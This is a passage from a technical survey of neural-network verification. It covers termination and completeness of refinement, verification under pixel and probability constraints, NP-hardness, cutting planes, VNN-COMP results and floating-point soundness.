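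In practice, programs add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. The first value in the example becomes t/√(t² + ε), which is continuous. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a Lipschitz constant for the layer of N/√ε times the largest scaling weight, where N is the number of values. With ε = 0.00001, N = 2 and scaling weights of 1, this is about 632, while the true slope at t = 0 is about 316. Adding ε therefore restores the termination guarantee, but a verifier may need very small boxes wherever the values are nearly equal.

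*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Batch normalisation, by contrast, uses fixed statistics after training, so it is an affine function of the input. During training, its output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, so the network doesn't define a single function f(x) to verify.

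### Ratios in the requirement

A requirement can be discontinuous even if the network is continuous. Suppose a network's two outputs equal its inputs x₁ and x₂ on the unit square, and the requirement is that x₁/(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds 2. The ratio takes every value from 0 to 1 arbitrarily close to the corner (0, 0), so no value at the corner makes it continuous. The margin, 2 minus the ratio, is at least 1 everywhere except at the corner. But on any box that touches the corner, the interval for the denominator includes zero, so the lower bound on the margin is −∞.

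When the denominator is never negative, multiplying both sides by it gives a continuous requirement. In the example, the new margin is 2(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₁ + 2x₂. This is zero at the corner, so the multiplication turns a margin of at least 1 into the zero-margin case. Neither problem arises if the denominator stays above some positive number throughout X.

### Changing at most k pixels

The termination theorem does not require X to be convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of images that differ from a given image in at most k pixels is not convex. For example, when k = 1, averaging two images that each change a different pixel can produce an image with two changed pixels.

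The set X of images with at most k changed pixels is still compact. For every choice of k pixels, the images in which only these pixels vary form a closed box, and X is the union of finitely many such boxes. The images with exactly k changed pixels do not form a closed set, because a change can shrink to zero in the limit, leaving fewer than k changed pixels.

The practical obstacle is the number of boxes, which is about 2.4 trillion for a 28 × 28 image and k = 5. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing them by working with larger groups of images. Each group has a focus set S of pixels and a level l, and contains the images in X with at most k − l changed pixels outside S.

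Linear bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and each pixel can reduce this bound by a known amount. To bound the margin over all of X, the verifier subtracts the k largest reductions from the bound's value at the original image. If that value is 8, k = 2, and four pixels can reduce it by 5, 4, 1 and 1, the result is 8 − 9 = −1, which is inconclusive.

The verifier can now form four groups, each with one of the pixels as its focus set and level 1. At most one pixel outside the focus set may change. For the two groups whose focus pixel has a reduction of 1, the lower bound is 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, so the verifier discards them. The other two groups still have a bound of −1, but the verifier can recompute the linear bound for each, which may tighten it.

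FocusBranch splits an undecided group in one of two ways. If the focus set contains more than l pixels, FocusBranch replaces it with several smaller focus sets that together contain every choice of l pixels from the original. For example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair from {1, 3, 7, 8}, so three groups can replace one at level 2. If the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds each remaining pixel in turn and raises the level by one.

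Every split shrinks the focus set or raises the level, so the number of splits is finite. A group at level k whose focus set has k pixels is one of the original boxes. If FocusBranch can't settle such a box with bounds, it calls a mixed-integer solver. Deng and colleagues prove that FocusBranch is sound if the solver is sound, and that it verifies every robust network if the solver is also complete. If the network isn't robust, a complete solver finds a counterexample in one of the boxes the bounds leave undecided.

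Even a single box contains infinitely many images, so the exactness comes from the mixed-integer solver. With k = 5, FocusBranch verified 87.2 percent of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5 percent for the strongest earlier tool. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9 and 61.4 percent.

### Probabilities instead of all inputs

Compactness is unnecessary if the claim concerns the probability of meeting a requirement. PV, the verifier of Boetius and colleagues, accepts inputs with unbounded ranges, as long as it can compute the probability of any box. It checks claims of the form

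F(p₁, …, p_v) ≥ 0,

where each p_i is the probability that a margin g_i is at least zero. One such claim is demographic parity, which requires the rate of "yes" decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least, say, 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. Here F is p₁p₄/(p₂p₃) − 0.8. The probabilities p₂ and p₄ are those of belonging to the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, and p₁ and p₃ are those of belonging to the respective group and getting a "yes".

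For each probability, PV runs a separate refinement loop that keeps a lower bound ℓ, initially 0, and an upper bound u, initially 1. In each round it does the following:

1. It selects the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
2. It bounds the margin on each of them.
3. If the margin is at least zero throughout a box, PV adds the box's probability to ℓ. If the margin is negative throughout, PV subtracts the probability from u.
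4. It splits the remaining boxes.

PV halves bounded ranges. It cuts (−∞, ∞) at zero and [a, ∞) at the larger of 2a and 1. Suppose x is at least zero, exceeds t with probability e^−t, and has margin g(x) = 1.5 − x. If PV processes one box at a time, it starts as follows.

| Box | Probability | Bounds on g | Action | ℓ and u afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, ∞) | 1 | −∞ to 1.5 | split at 1 | 0 and 1 |
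| [0, 1] | 0.632 | 0.5 to 1.5 | add to ℓ | 0.632 and 1 |
| [1, ∞) | 0.368 | −∞ to 0.5 | split at 2 | 0.632 and 1 |
| [1, 2] | 0.233 | −0.5 to 0.5 | split at 1.5 | 0.632 and 1 |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.145 | 0 to 0.5 | add to ℓ | 0.777 and 1 |
| [2, ∞) | 0.135 | −∞ to −0.5 | subtract from u | 0.777 and 0.865 |

The true probability is 1 − e^−1.5, or about 0.777. From here on, PV keeps splitting the box next to 1.5, and u approaches the true value.

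In this run PV could decide the unbounded piece, but it can prove a probability bound without doing so. For 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), interval arithmetic never decides a piece that extends to infinity, so ordinary refinement can never prove the requirement for all inputs. With the same distribution, the piece [8, ∞) has probability about 0.0003. Once PV has decided everything below 8, it has therefore proved that the requirement holds with probability at least 0.9996.

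After each round, PV computes bounds on F from the current bounds on the probabilities. Suppose both groups have probability 0.5, p₁ lies between 0.20 and 0.24, and p₃ lies between 0.22 and 0.26. The ratio of the two "yes" rates is then between 0.77 and 1.09, so it may or may not reach 0.8. If further refinement narrows p₁ to [0.215, 0.225] and p₃ to [0.235, 0.245], the ratio is at least 0.87 and the claim holds.

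PV is complete with suitable bounds, splits and selection under Assumption 1 (Boetius and colleagues, Theorem 2). This assumption requires that F is not zero and that each margin is zero with probability zero. The main step is to show that ℓ and u converge to the true probability. Take any input x with g(x) ≠ 0. If the boxes around x keep shrinking, the bounds on g eventually have the same sign as g(x), and PV decides the box. The region that stays undecided forever therefore contains only inputs with g(x) = 0, apart from a set of probability zero. The whole region has probability zero by Assumption 1, so the probability of the undecided boxes goes to zero. The bounds on F then converge to its true value, and because that value is not zero, their sign eventually decides the claim.

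This argument applies to one input at a time, so it doesn't require uniform continuity or a finite cover. Boetius and colleagues assume that the network is Lipschitz, but the argument also works for a network with jumps if the inputs where it jumps have probability zero and the bounds converge at all other inputs. A hard threshold on a continuously distributed input usually meets this condition.

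Assumption 1 excludes margins g that are zero on a large region. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero on all of [0, 1], so it meets the requirement g ≥ 0 everywhere. But interval arithmetic bounds it by [−w, w] on an interior box of width w, so PV never decides these boxes. Requiring g ≥ ε instead satisfies the condition on g if g = ε has probability zero, and such an ε > 0 always exists. However, this change can reverse the answer. In this example, it lowers the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0.

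A claim about probabilities is also weaker than a claim about all inputs, because even a proof that g ≥ 0 with probability 1 allows violations on a set of probability zero.

Boetius and colleagues compared splitting rules on 18 fairness problems, which also test verifiers on unbounded inputs because every variable except a person's sex is unbounded. PV solved four more of these problems within the time limit than the older verifier FairSquare. On the problems that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

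The best-known comparison by Boetius and colleagues uses bounded inputs. They took a network from the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu and chose 25 reference inputs at random, five for each possible advisory. They let the first two input variables vary uniformly by up to 5 percent of their full range and bounded the probability of each of the five advisories. PV took 21 seconds on average on these 125 problems, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. The reported average for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, was 33 minutes on the same kind of problem. Boetius and colleagues could not rerun SpaceScanner because its code is not public, and the reference inputs differed. But SpaceScanner ran on faster hardware, so hardware does not explain PV's advantage.

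Convergence can still be slow when a user needs a precise probability. For another ACAS Xu network, PV computed lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs that violate a safety property. The bounds were 0.17 and 2.92 percent after 10 seconds, and 1.12 and 1.75 percent after an hour. Another tool, ProVe_SLR, took 8 hours and 46 minutes to compute the exact share, 1.43 percent.

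## How many refinement steps does a proof take?

Completeness guarantees that refinement ends after finitely many steps, but it doesn't limit how many. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of inputs under input splitting, or with the number of neurons that can change state under neuron splitting.

### Counting boxes

Let X be a box in n dimensions with sides of length s, and let the worst-case margin m be positive. Suppose that g changes by at most K·t when no coordinate changes by more than t. On a smaller box with centre c and sides of length w, the bounds g(c) ± K·w/2 are then valid and have a gap of K·w. The verifier can discard the box once the gap is at most m, so w = m/K is small enough. Cutting every side of X into pieces of this length gives about

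(K·s/m)^n boxes.

With K = 10, m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, each side needs 20 pieces. This makes 3.2 million boxes for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which have n = 5 inputs, and about 10^1020 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. These counts are higher than necessary because, as before, w = 2m/K is enough for these centre bounds. Using it halves the number of pieces per side and leaves 10^784 boxes for the image.

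A verifier that uses only K and evaluations of g cannot improve on the smaller count. Suppose that g equals m everywhere and the verifier has evaluated it at N points. If some point p of X differs from each of them by more than m/K in at least one coordinate, another function with the same K equals m at all N points but is negative at p. Both functions give the same values at the N points, so the verifier cannot rule out the second. A proof therefore requires boxes with sides 2m/K centred at the N points to cover X, so N is at least (K·s/(2m))^n.

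Interval arithmetic also uses the formula of the network, but this doesn't always help. Consider

g(x) = m + Σ (ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(x_i)) on X = [0, s]^n.

The margin is m everywhere, while the interval lower bound on a box is m minus the sum of its side lengths. The verifier can discard the box only if this sum is at most m, and such a box has volume at most (m/n)^n. Every proof by interval arithmetic therefore needs at least (n·s/m)^n boxes, no matter where the verifier cuts. For five inputs with the same s and m, this is at least 100,000 boxes. CROWN proves the claim in one step because all the neurons are active on X and the terms cancel.

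Many problems need far fewer boxes than the formula gives, because most of X has a margin well above m. In the running example on [−1, 1.3], four intervals were enough, while equal pieces required 35. The reduction depends on the shape of g near its minimum.

### How fast the error shrinks

When m is positive, the error of the lower bound (the smallest margin on the box minus L) determines which boxes remain undecided. This error can shrink much faster than the gap U − L.

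Suppose that g has its minimum at a point inside X and grows quadratically around it, so that the margin at distance r is about m + q·r². A box at that distance stays undecided only if the error exceeds m + q·r². While m is still negligible compared with the error, two cases behave very differently:

- **Error C·w:** boxes stay undecided out to a distance of about √(C·w/q). Their number is proportional to (C/(q·w))^(n/2), so it grows like w^(−n/2) as the boxes shrink.
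- **Error C·w²:** boxes stay undecided out to a distance of about w·√(C/q), which is a fixed number of box widths. Their number therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on w.

For two inputs with C = q = 1, the counts are as follows.

| Box width w | Undecided boxes with error w | Undecided boxes with error w² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 310 | at most 9 |
| 0.001 | about 3,100 | at most 9 |
| 0.0001 | about 31,000 | at most 9 |

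Researchers in global optimisation call this pile-up of small boxes around a minimum the cluster problem, after a 1994 paper by Du and Kearfott. In *The cluster problem revisited* (2014), Wechsung, Schaber and Barton confirmed that the error must shrink at least quadratically to avoid the exponential growth, and found that the constant C matters too. If C is small enough compared with q, the cluster disappears. Otherwise, the upper bound on the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with n.

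VPN, the verifier for polynomial networks, meets the quadratic condition because its correction term shrinks in proportion to w². Plain interval arithmetic generally has an error proportional to w.

The margin g of a ReLU network is piecewise affine, so its minimum is usually either sharp or flat. At a sharp minimum, g rises at a rate of at least q in every direction. Boxes then stay undecided only within a distance of about C·w/q of the minimum, so their number stays limited even when the error is proportional to w. If g stays at its minimum along a d-dimensional piece of X, the number of undecided boxes can grow like w^(−d). Images come close to the flat case when many pixels hardly affect g, and input splitting then has to cut along directions in which g barely changes.

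### What NP-completeness means for neuron splitting

Neuron splitting does not require dividing up the input space, but a network with N ReLU neurons has 2^N possible activation patterns. Katz and colleagues claimed in the 2017 Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), but find gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness.

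To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess an input that violates the requirement and run the network on it. This is a short proof only if the input can be written with few digits, but they don't bound the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each neuron. Once the states are fixed, a linear program decides in polynomial time whether a violation with that pattern exists. Solvable linear programs with rational coefficients also have solutions of limited length, so every violated requirement has a counterexample with few digits, which completes the original proof. The same argument shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

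The hardness half translates logic puzzles into networks. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to choose truth values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

- "not x" as 1 − x
- "x or y or z" as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- "and" by adding the clause values and checking that the sum equals the number of clauses.

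However, a network's inputs are real numbers, so three inputs of 1/3 make the "or" equal to 1 although none of them is true. The construction must therefore rule out such values. Sälzer and Lange found that the original proof did this incorrectly, and repaired it. Two neurons per input are enough to restrict it to 0 and 1, because ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) equals 1/2 only at those two values.

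They also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when all weights and biases take only three values, which are zero, one negative number and one positive number.

With neuron splitting, no splitting rule can keep the number of subproblems polynomial for every true claim unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. When the loop returns "holds", the discarded subproblems form a proof, and a linear program can check each one. If the best choice of splits always kept their number polynomial, every true claim would have a short proof, and NP-completeness would then make NP and coNP equal. A false claim always has a short disproof, namely a counterexample, although finding it can be hard.

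The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, included such puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables, translated into networks with one hidden layer. The requirement is false for the 50 formulas that have a solution and true for the 50 that have none. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA) solved all 100. PyRAT refuted all 50 false requirements but proved only 9 of the 50 true ones, and nnenum refuted 35 and proved 9. The theorem concerns how the effort grows with the size of the hardest problems, so the perfect scores don't contradict it.

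In Li and colleagues' experiments with trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the running time of mixed-integer programming also grew exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. The time their own method took to compute an upper bound grew polynomially, but an upper bound alone can only refute a requirement.

### Networks that need little or no refinement

A network can also be built so that simple bounds are tight without refinement. Interval arithmetic is exact for 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1), but it overestimates when the same function is computed as the difference of two scores. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a compact set and any δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box. A claim that holds for such a network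 with a margin above 2δ can therefore be proved in one step.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2022) extends the theorem to most activation functions in use, including sigmoids, but its construction can need exponentially many neurons. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient construction exists in general, even when starting from a robust network. Avoiding refinement therefore moves the computation into building the network.

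Even with unlimited neurons, interval arithmetic can't be exact for a function as simple as |x|. If we apply interval arithmetic to any ReLU network that computes |x|, using a small input interval [−a, b] around 0, each neuron's interval extends some distance below and above the neuron's value at x = 0. In the first layer, these distances are multiples of a or b. A weighted sum adds multiples of them, and ReLU either keeps a distance or replaces it with zero. So in every layer, the distances have the form αa + βb, with α, β ≥ 0.

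The true maximum of |x| on [−a, b] is the larger of a and b. An upper bound of the form αa + βb is valid for all small a and b only if α and β are both at least 1, so on [−a, a] the bound is at least 2a, twice the true maximum. With any ReLU network for |x|, interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove |x| ≤ 1.5a on very small intervals [−a, a] without splitting, although the claim has a margin of a/2. For the usual network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one split at 0 makes the upper bound exact.

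Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove a broader limit in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). For every network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval arithmetic can't prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, in which δ is fixed before the network is built, because interval arithmetic can still fail to prove claims with margins smaller than δ.

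### Cutting planes

A verifier can also reduce the number of splits by reusing what it learns from the subproblems it has discarded. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = 1.25 − a − b on [−1, 1]²,

where a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1). The sum a + b is never above 1, so m = 0.25. Both neurons have arguments between −3 and 1. The triangle relaxation therefore gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/4 and b ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 2)/4, which allows a + b = 1.5 at (0, 1). The lower bound is −0.25, and the verifier must refine.

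The two neurons are both active only at (0, 1), where a and b are zero and the margin is 1.25. The verifier can discard this case. In the mixed-integer encoding, δ_a and δ_b equal 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the discarded case corresponds to a new constraint:

δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1.

Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it removes part of the relaxed problem without removing any possible violation. The encoding already requires a ≤ δ_a and b ≤ δ_b, so with the cut, a + b is at most 1 even when δ_a and δ_b are fractions. The lower bound then rises to its exact value of 0.25.

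A single split would also have been enough for one pair of neurons. Suppose instead that the network has k copies of the pair, each with its own two inputs, and that the margin is k + 0.25 minus the sum of all the neurons. Each pair that the verifier hasn't split adds 0.5 to the relaxed maximum of the sum, which is more than the true minimum margin of 0.25, so the verifier has to split every pair. Neuron splitting with the triangle relaxation therefore needs at least 2^k subproblems. With one cut per pair, a single linear program completes the proof. For k = 50, that means 50 cuts instead of about 10^15 subproblems.

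BICCOS, a method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), finds cuts of this kind during branch and bound. Suppose the verifier has discarded a subproblem in which p neurons are active and some others are inactive. No violation has this combination of states, so

(sum of δ over the active neurons) − (sum of δ over the inactive neurons) ≤ p − 1.

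A constraint, or cut, from a subproblem deep in the search involves many neurons and hardly restricts any other subproblem. To get cuts that involve fewer neurons and can tighten more subproblems, BICCOS removes splits from the combination and checks whether the bounds still prove the requirement without them. At the start, it also runs several short searches with different splits to collect useful cuts.

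Reluplex and Planet already recorded contradictory combinations to skip them later. Kaulen and colleagues list this technique, conflict-driven clause learning, as the core of NeuralSAT. A cut also tightens the bounds of subproblems that contain only part of a contradictory combination.

The version of α,β-CROWN that won VNN-COMP 2025 combines β-CROWN with BICCOS and a newer method, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify reduces problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. The contest ran the tool with all its techniques together, so the results don't show how much BICCOS's cuts contributed.

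### What complete tools solve within the time limit

VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, each a set of related problems. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose its time limits. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems and 606 of the 749 extended ones. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | "Holds" | "Violated" | Unsolved |
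|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 of 1,080 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 of 200 |
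| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 of 200 |

"Unsolved" covers timeouts, crashes and the answer "unknown". Kaulen and colleagues do not count these separately. Another tool, NNV, returned "holds" on 190 of the CIFAR-100 problems, but some of these answers were wrong.

The α,β-CROWN team removed images that a plain CROWN-style method could already verify from the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks. For the transformers, it also removed images on which an attack found a counterexample. A tool may therefore be able to settle a much higher share of ordinary images than of the images in these benchmarks.

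The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The VGG-16 problems allow between one and all 150,528 pixel values to change, and a small perturbation leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The transformers also contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLU.

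The generator for ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the contest, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can change state while it still computes the same function. On a mixture of original and rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The published counts don't separate the original problems from the rewritten ones, so they don't show how much harder the rewriting made each problem.

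A complete tool can still leave most of a benchmark unsolved. PyRAT's developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches an answer "given enough time". Within the 100-second limit, it solved 86 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. nnenum's developers also describe it as complete, and it solved 23 of the 180 problems in the CORA benchmark, which uses short time limits to encourage fast verification. α,β-CROWN solved 153 of the 180.

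Time limits also make old and new results hard to compare. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within 116 seconds each, and nnenum needed less than three seconds for most of them. Part of this progress comes from hardware, but a faster computer helps little when the search tree doubles at every level. The β-CROWN experiments examined about 208,000 subproblems per property on average, and a balanced tree of that size is about 17 levels deep. Doubling the time limit adds one level. If a proof needs ten more levels on every branch, a 100-second run would take about 28 hours.

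## Do the guarantees hold for the program that runs?

The theorems so far describe a network that computes with real numbers and a verifier that computes its bounds without error. Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of bits and round the result of almost every operation. A guarantee about a running program therefore depends on three different things:

- the real-valued network f, which the weights define in exact arithmetic
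- the verifier's computation of bounds on f, which usually involves rounding of its own
- the deployed network, which is the function that the running program computes in finite precision.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its "holds" verdicts are correct for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed network. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

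### What rounding does to a margin

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which have the form s·2^e for whole numbers s and e. In double precision, s has at most 53 binary digits, and in single precision at most 24. Every whole number up to 2^53 is therefore a double, but just above 2^53 only the even ones are. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two doubles, and the default rounding rule returns 2^53. The order of a calculation can then change its result:

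- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic both equal 1. The result also depends on the precision, since (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neuron in a large network adds hundreds of terms or more, and an ONNX file does not fix their order. The software library, the processor and the number of inputs the program handles at once can all affect this order. On parallel hardware, it may change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the deployed output at x as a set of possible results, all of which must meet the requirement.

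Suppose a program for the running example computes the scores s₀ = 2a + b + 1 and s₁ = −a + b + 2 in double precision and then subtracts them. The real-valued margin is zero at x = 4/3, which is not a double. The table shows the four doubles closest to 4/3, with all values in units of 2^−52 (about 2.2·10^−16).

| Input minus 4/3 | Real-valued margin | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| −4/3 | 4 | 4 |
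| −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −2 | 0 |
| 5/3 | −5 | −4 |

Rounding can both create and remove violations. For an input just below 4/3, the real-valued network gives the correct class the highest score, but the computed scores are equal. If the program gives ties to the class with the lowest number, as in Bollig's definition, the deployed network gets this input wrong. Just above 4/3, the real-valued network violates the requirement, but the computed scores are again equal, so the deployed network counts as correct under a convention that accepts ties.

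### A smallest margin without continuity

A program can receive only finitely many inputs, because each number has a fixed number of bits. If the program always returns the same output for the same input, its margin has a smallest value on any nonempty set of inputs, even if the set is not compact or the function is not continuous. On [−1, 4/3], the real-valued margin reaches zero only at 4/3, which the program cannot receive. The program's smallest margin is 2^−52 if it computes the merged formula 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1), and 0 if it computes the two scores separately.

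In principle, one can verify such a program by running it on every input. If the input is one single-precision number, this takes about 4.3 billion runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, did this to find the true answers for some of their test problems. Two such numbers would take about 1.8·10^19 runs, so networks that take several numbers still need a proof that covers many inputs at once.

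The continuity argument does not provide such a proof. The deployed network is a step function, since its output can only move from one floating-point number to another, and the steps do not shrink as inputs get closer together. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that the floating-point execution of a network is therefore not a Lipschitz function. For example, x + 1 has slope 1 in exact arithmetic, but in double precision the result is 1 at x = 2^−53 and 1 + 2^−52 at the next double, which is 2^−105 larger. Between these two inputs, the result increases by about 9·10^15 times as much as x does.

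Rounding can make an increasing function decrease. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at an input 0.0000029 larger. This happens because the denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator. Interval arithmetic evaluates an increasing function only at the ends of an interval, so it can miss an output of the deployed SoftSign. The credit-score requirement is especially vulnerable to rounding, because its worst-case margin is never positive.

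### Rounding outward

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For (2^53 + 1) − 2^53, the sum is bounded by [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. With this rule, interval arithmetic is sound for the real-valued network even though the verifier computes in floating point.

However, it is no longer complete, even for problems with a nonzero margin. The convergence proofs assumed that the bounds are exact on a box containing a single point. For the double just above 4/3, outward rounding gives the bounds −4 and 0 in the units of the table, while the true margin is −2. The verifier cannot return "violated" because the upper bound is not negative. It also cannot split a single double, so it has to return "unknown" or switch to more precise arithmetic. In general, a verifier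 with fixed precision may fail to decide a problem whose worst-case margin is smaller than the verifier's rounding errors.

Neuron splitting has a similar weakness in practice. Its answers are exact only if the linear or mixed-integer programs are solved exactly, but common solvers also compute in floating point. Szász and colleagues warn that heuristics inside these solvers can break soundness.

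### When the bounds also cover the deployed output

Outward rounding accounts for the errors that can arise in the verifier's own order of operations. Szász and colleagues studied whether the resulting interval also contains the value that the deployed program computes. They considered only sums of fixed numbers, because every network contains sums and any problem with sums therefore affects networks too.

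They prove that the interval always contains the real-valued sum, and that it also contains the program's result if the program adds the numbers in the same order and precision as the verifier. The proof goes one addition at a time. Suppose the intervals [x_l, x_u] and [y_l, y_u] contain the program's intermediate results x and y, respectively. Since x_l + y_l ≤ x + y and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, rounding x_l + y_l down cannot give more than the program gets by rounding x + y. The same argument works for the upper end, so the new interval contains the program's next result.

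If the program may use several orders, it is enough to compute the lower bound in the order that gives the smallest floating-point result and the upper bound in the order that gives the largest. An arbitrary order is not enough. Take the numbers 1, 1 and 2^53:

- A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2^53 has nothing to round, so its interval contains only 2^53 + 2.
- A program that computes (2^53 + 1) + 1 with the default rounding rule returns 2^53.

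The verifier's interval describes the real-valued sum exactly, but it excludes the number the program returns. Exact rational arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would produce the same interval.

Finding an order that gives the smallest result is not easy either. Adding the largest numbers first does not always work, although small numbers can disappear when the program adds them to a large one. For 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first rounds up by 0.75 at every step and returns 2^53 + 6, while adding the small numbers first returns 2^53 + 4. Finding the order that minimises the worst-case rounding error is a closely related problem and is NP-hard. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is also NP-hard in general.

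More advanced bounds have the same limitation. For a sum of fixed numbers, CROWN has no relaxation to improve, so it evaluates the sum by interval arithmetic in its own order. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which track how errors in different quantities depend on each other, and widen each result to allow for rounding. This allowance can be too small. If the verifier adds nine ones and then 2^53, its lower bound is still at least 2^53 + 2 after widening, but a program that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones individually returns 2^53, which is below that bound.

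These failures have also appeared in experiments. Zombori and colleagues (2021) found that numerical errors inside a verifier could make it give a wrong assurance. Jia and Rinard (2021) found that complete verifiers could certify an input as robust even though the network, running in floating point, classified a nearby input differently. Szász and colleagues tested well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on how the program computes them, and all of them gave wrong assurances in some cases.

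A deployer can avoid the ordering problem by fixing the order, precision and rounding rule, and having the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit. As long as the result stays within range, adding such numbers needs no rounding, so the order does not matter.

### How often verifiers give wrong answers

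Wrong "holds" verdicts are hard to count because nobody knows the true answer to many difficult problems. If every attack and every other tool fails to find a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks trained to have known counterexamples that common attacks miss, so a "holds" verdict on one of these problems is immediately recognizable as false. The benchmark exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers.

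ACT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, includes a simpler test. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the outputs lie within the bounds it has computed. An output outside the bounds reveals an error, but the test can't prove that the bounds are correct.

The table draws on the contest reports and shows how many results the organisers counted as incorrect in the regular track, including "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample. A dash means the tool did not take part.

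| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

In 2025 the organisers scored the contest twice because they had found that the same counterexample could violate a requirement on one machine and meet it on another. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding. The organisers scored once without a tolerance, counting a counterexample only if it violated the requirement when they ran it, and once with a tolerance, also counting any that missed a violation by at most 10^−6.

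The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. All 433 additional ones were "holds" verdicts, since the number of accepted "holds" verdicts fell by 433 and the number of accepted "violated" verdicts didn't change. These "holds" verdicts may still be right, because an input that narrowly meets the requirement is compatible with a correct proof, as Charon's δ-counterexamples are.

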